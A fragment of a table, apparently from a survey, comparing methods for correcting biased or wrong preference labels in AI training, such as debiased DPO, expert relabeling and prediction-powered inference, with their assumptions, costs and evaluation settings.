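| Weights from an AI judge | The judge recognizes the bias, and some choices are right | A judge and a few checked examples of each bias | Simulated wrong labels on questions about cognitive biases | Only if correct choices on the same or similar pairs remain |
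| Debiased DPO | The trusted labels are correct and representative | A small trusted set | AI labels corrected with human labels or substitutes for them | Yes, if the trusted set covers that kind of error |
| Expert relabeling of suspicious groups | Experts are right, and visible features identify the groups | Expert time for each group | Small samples of Anthropic's preference data, with researchers among the judges | Yes |
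| Prediction-powered inference | The reference set represents the population | Reference labels and many cheaper judgements | Scientific data in fields such as astronomy and genomics | It corrects estimated rates, not individual labels |
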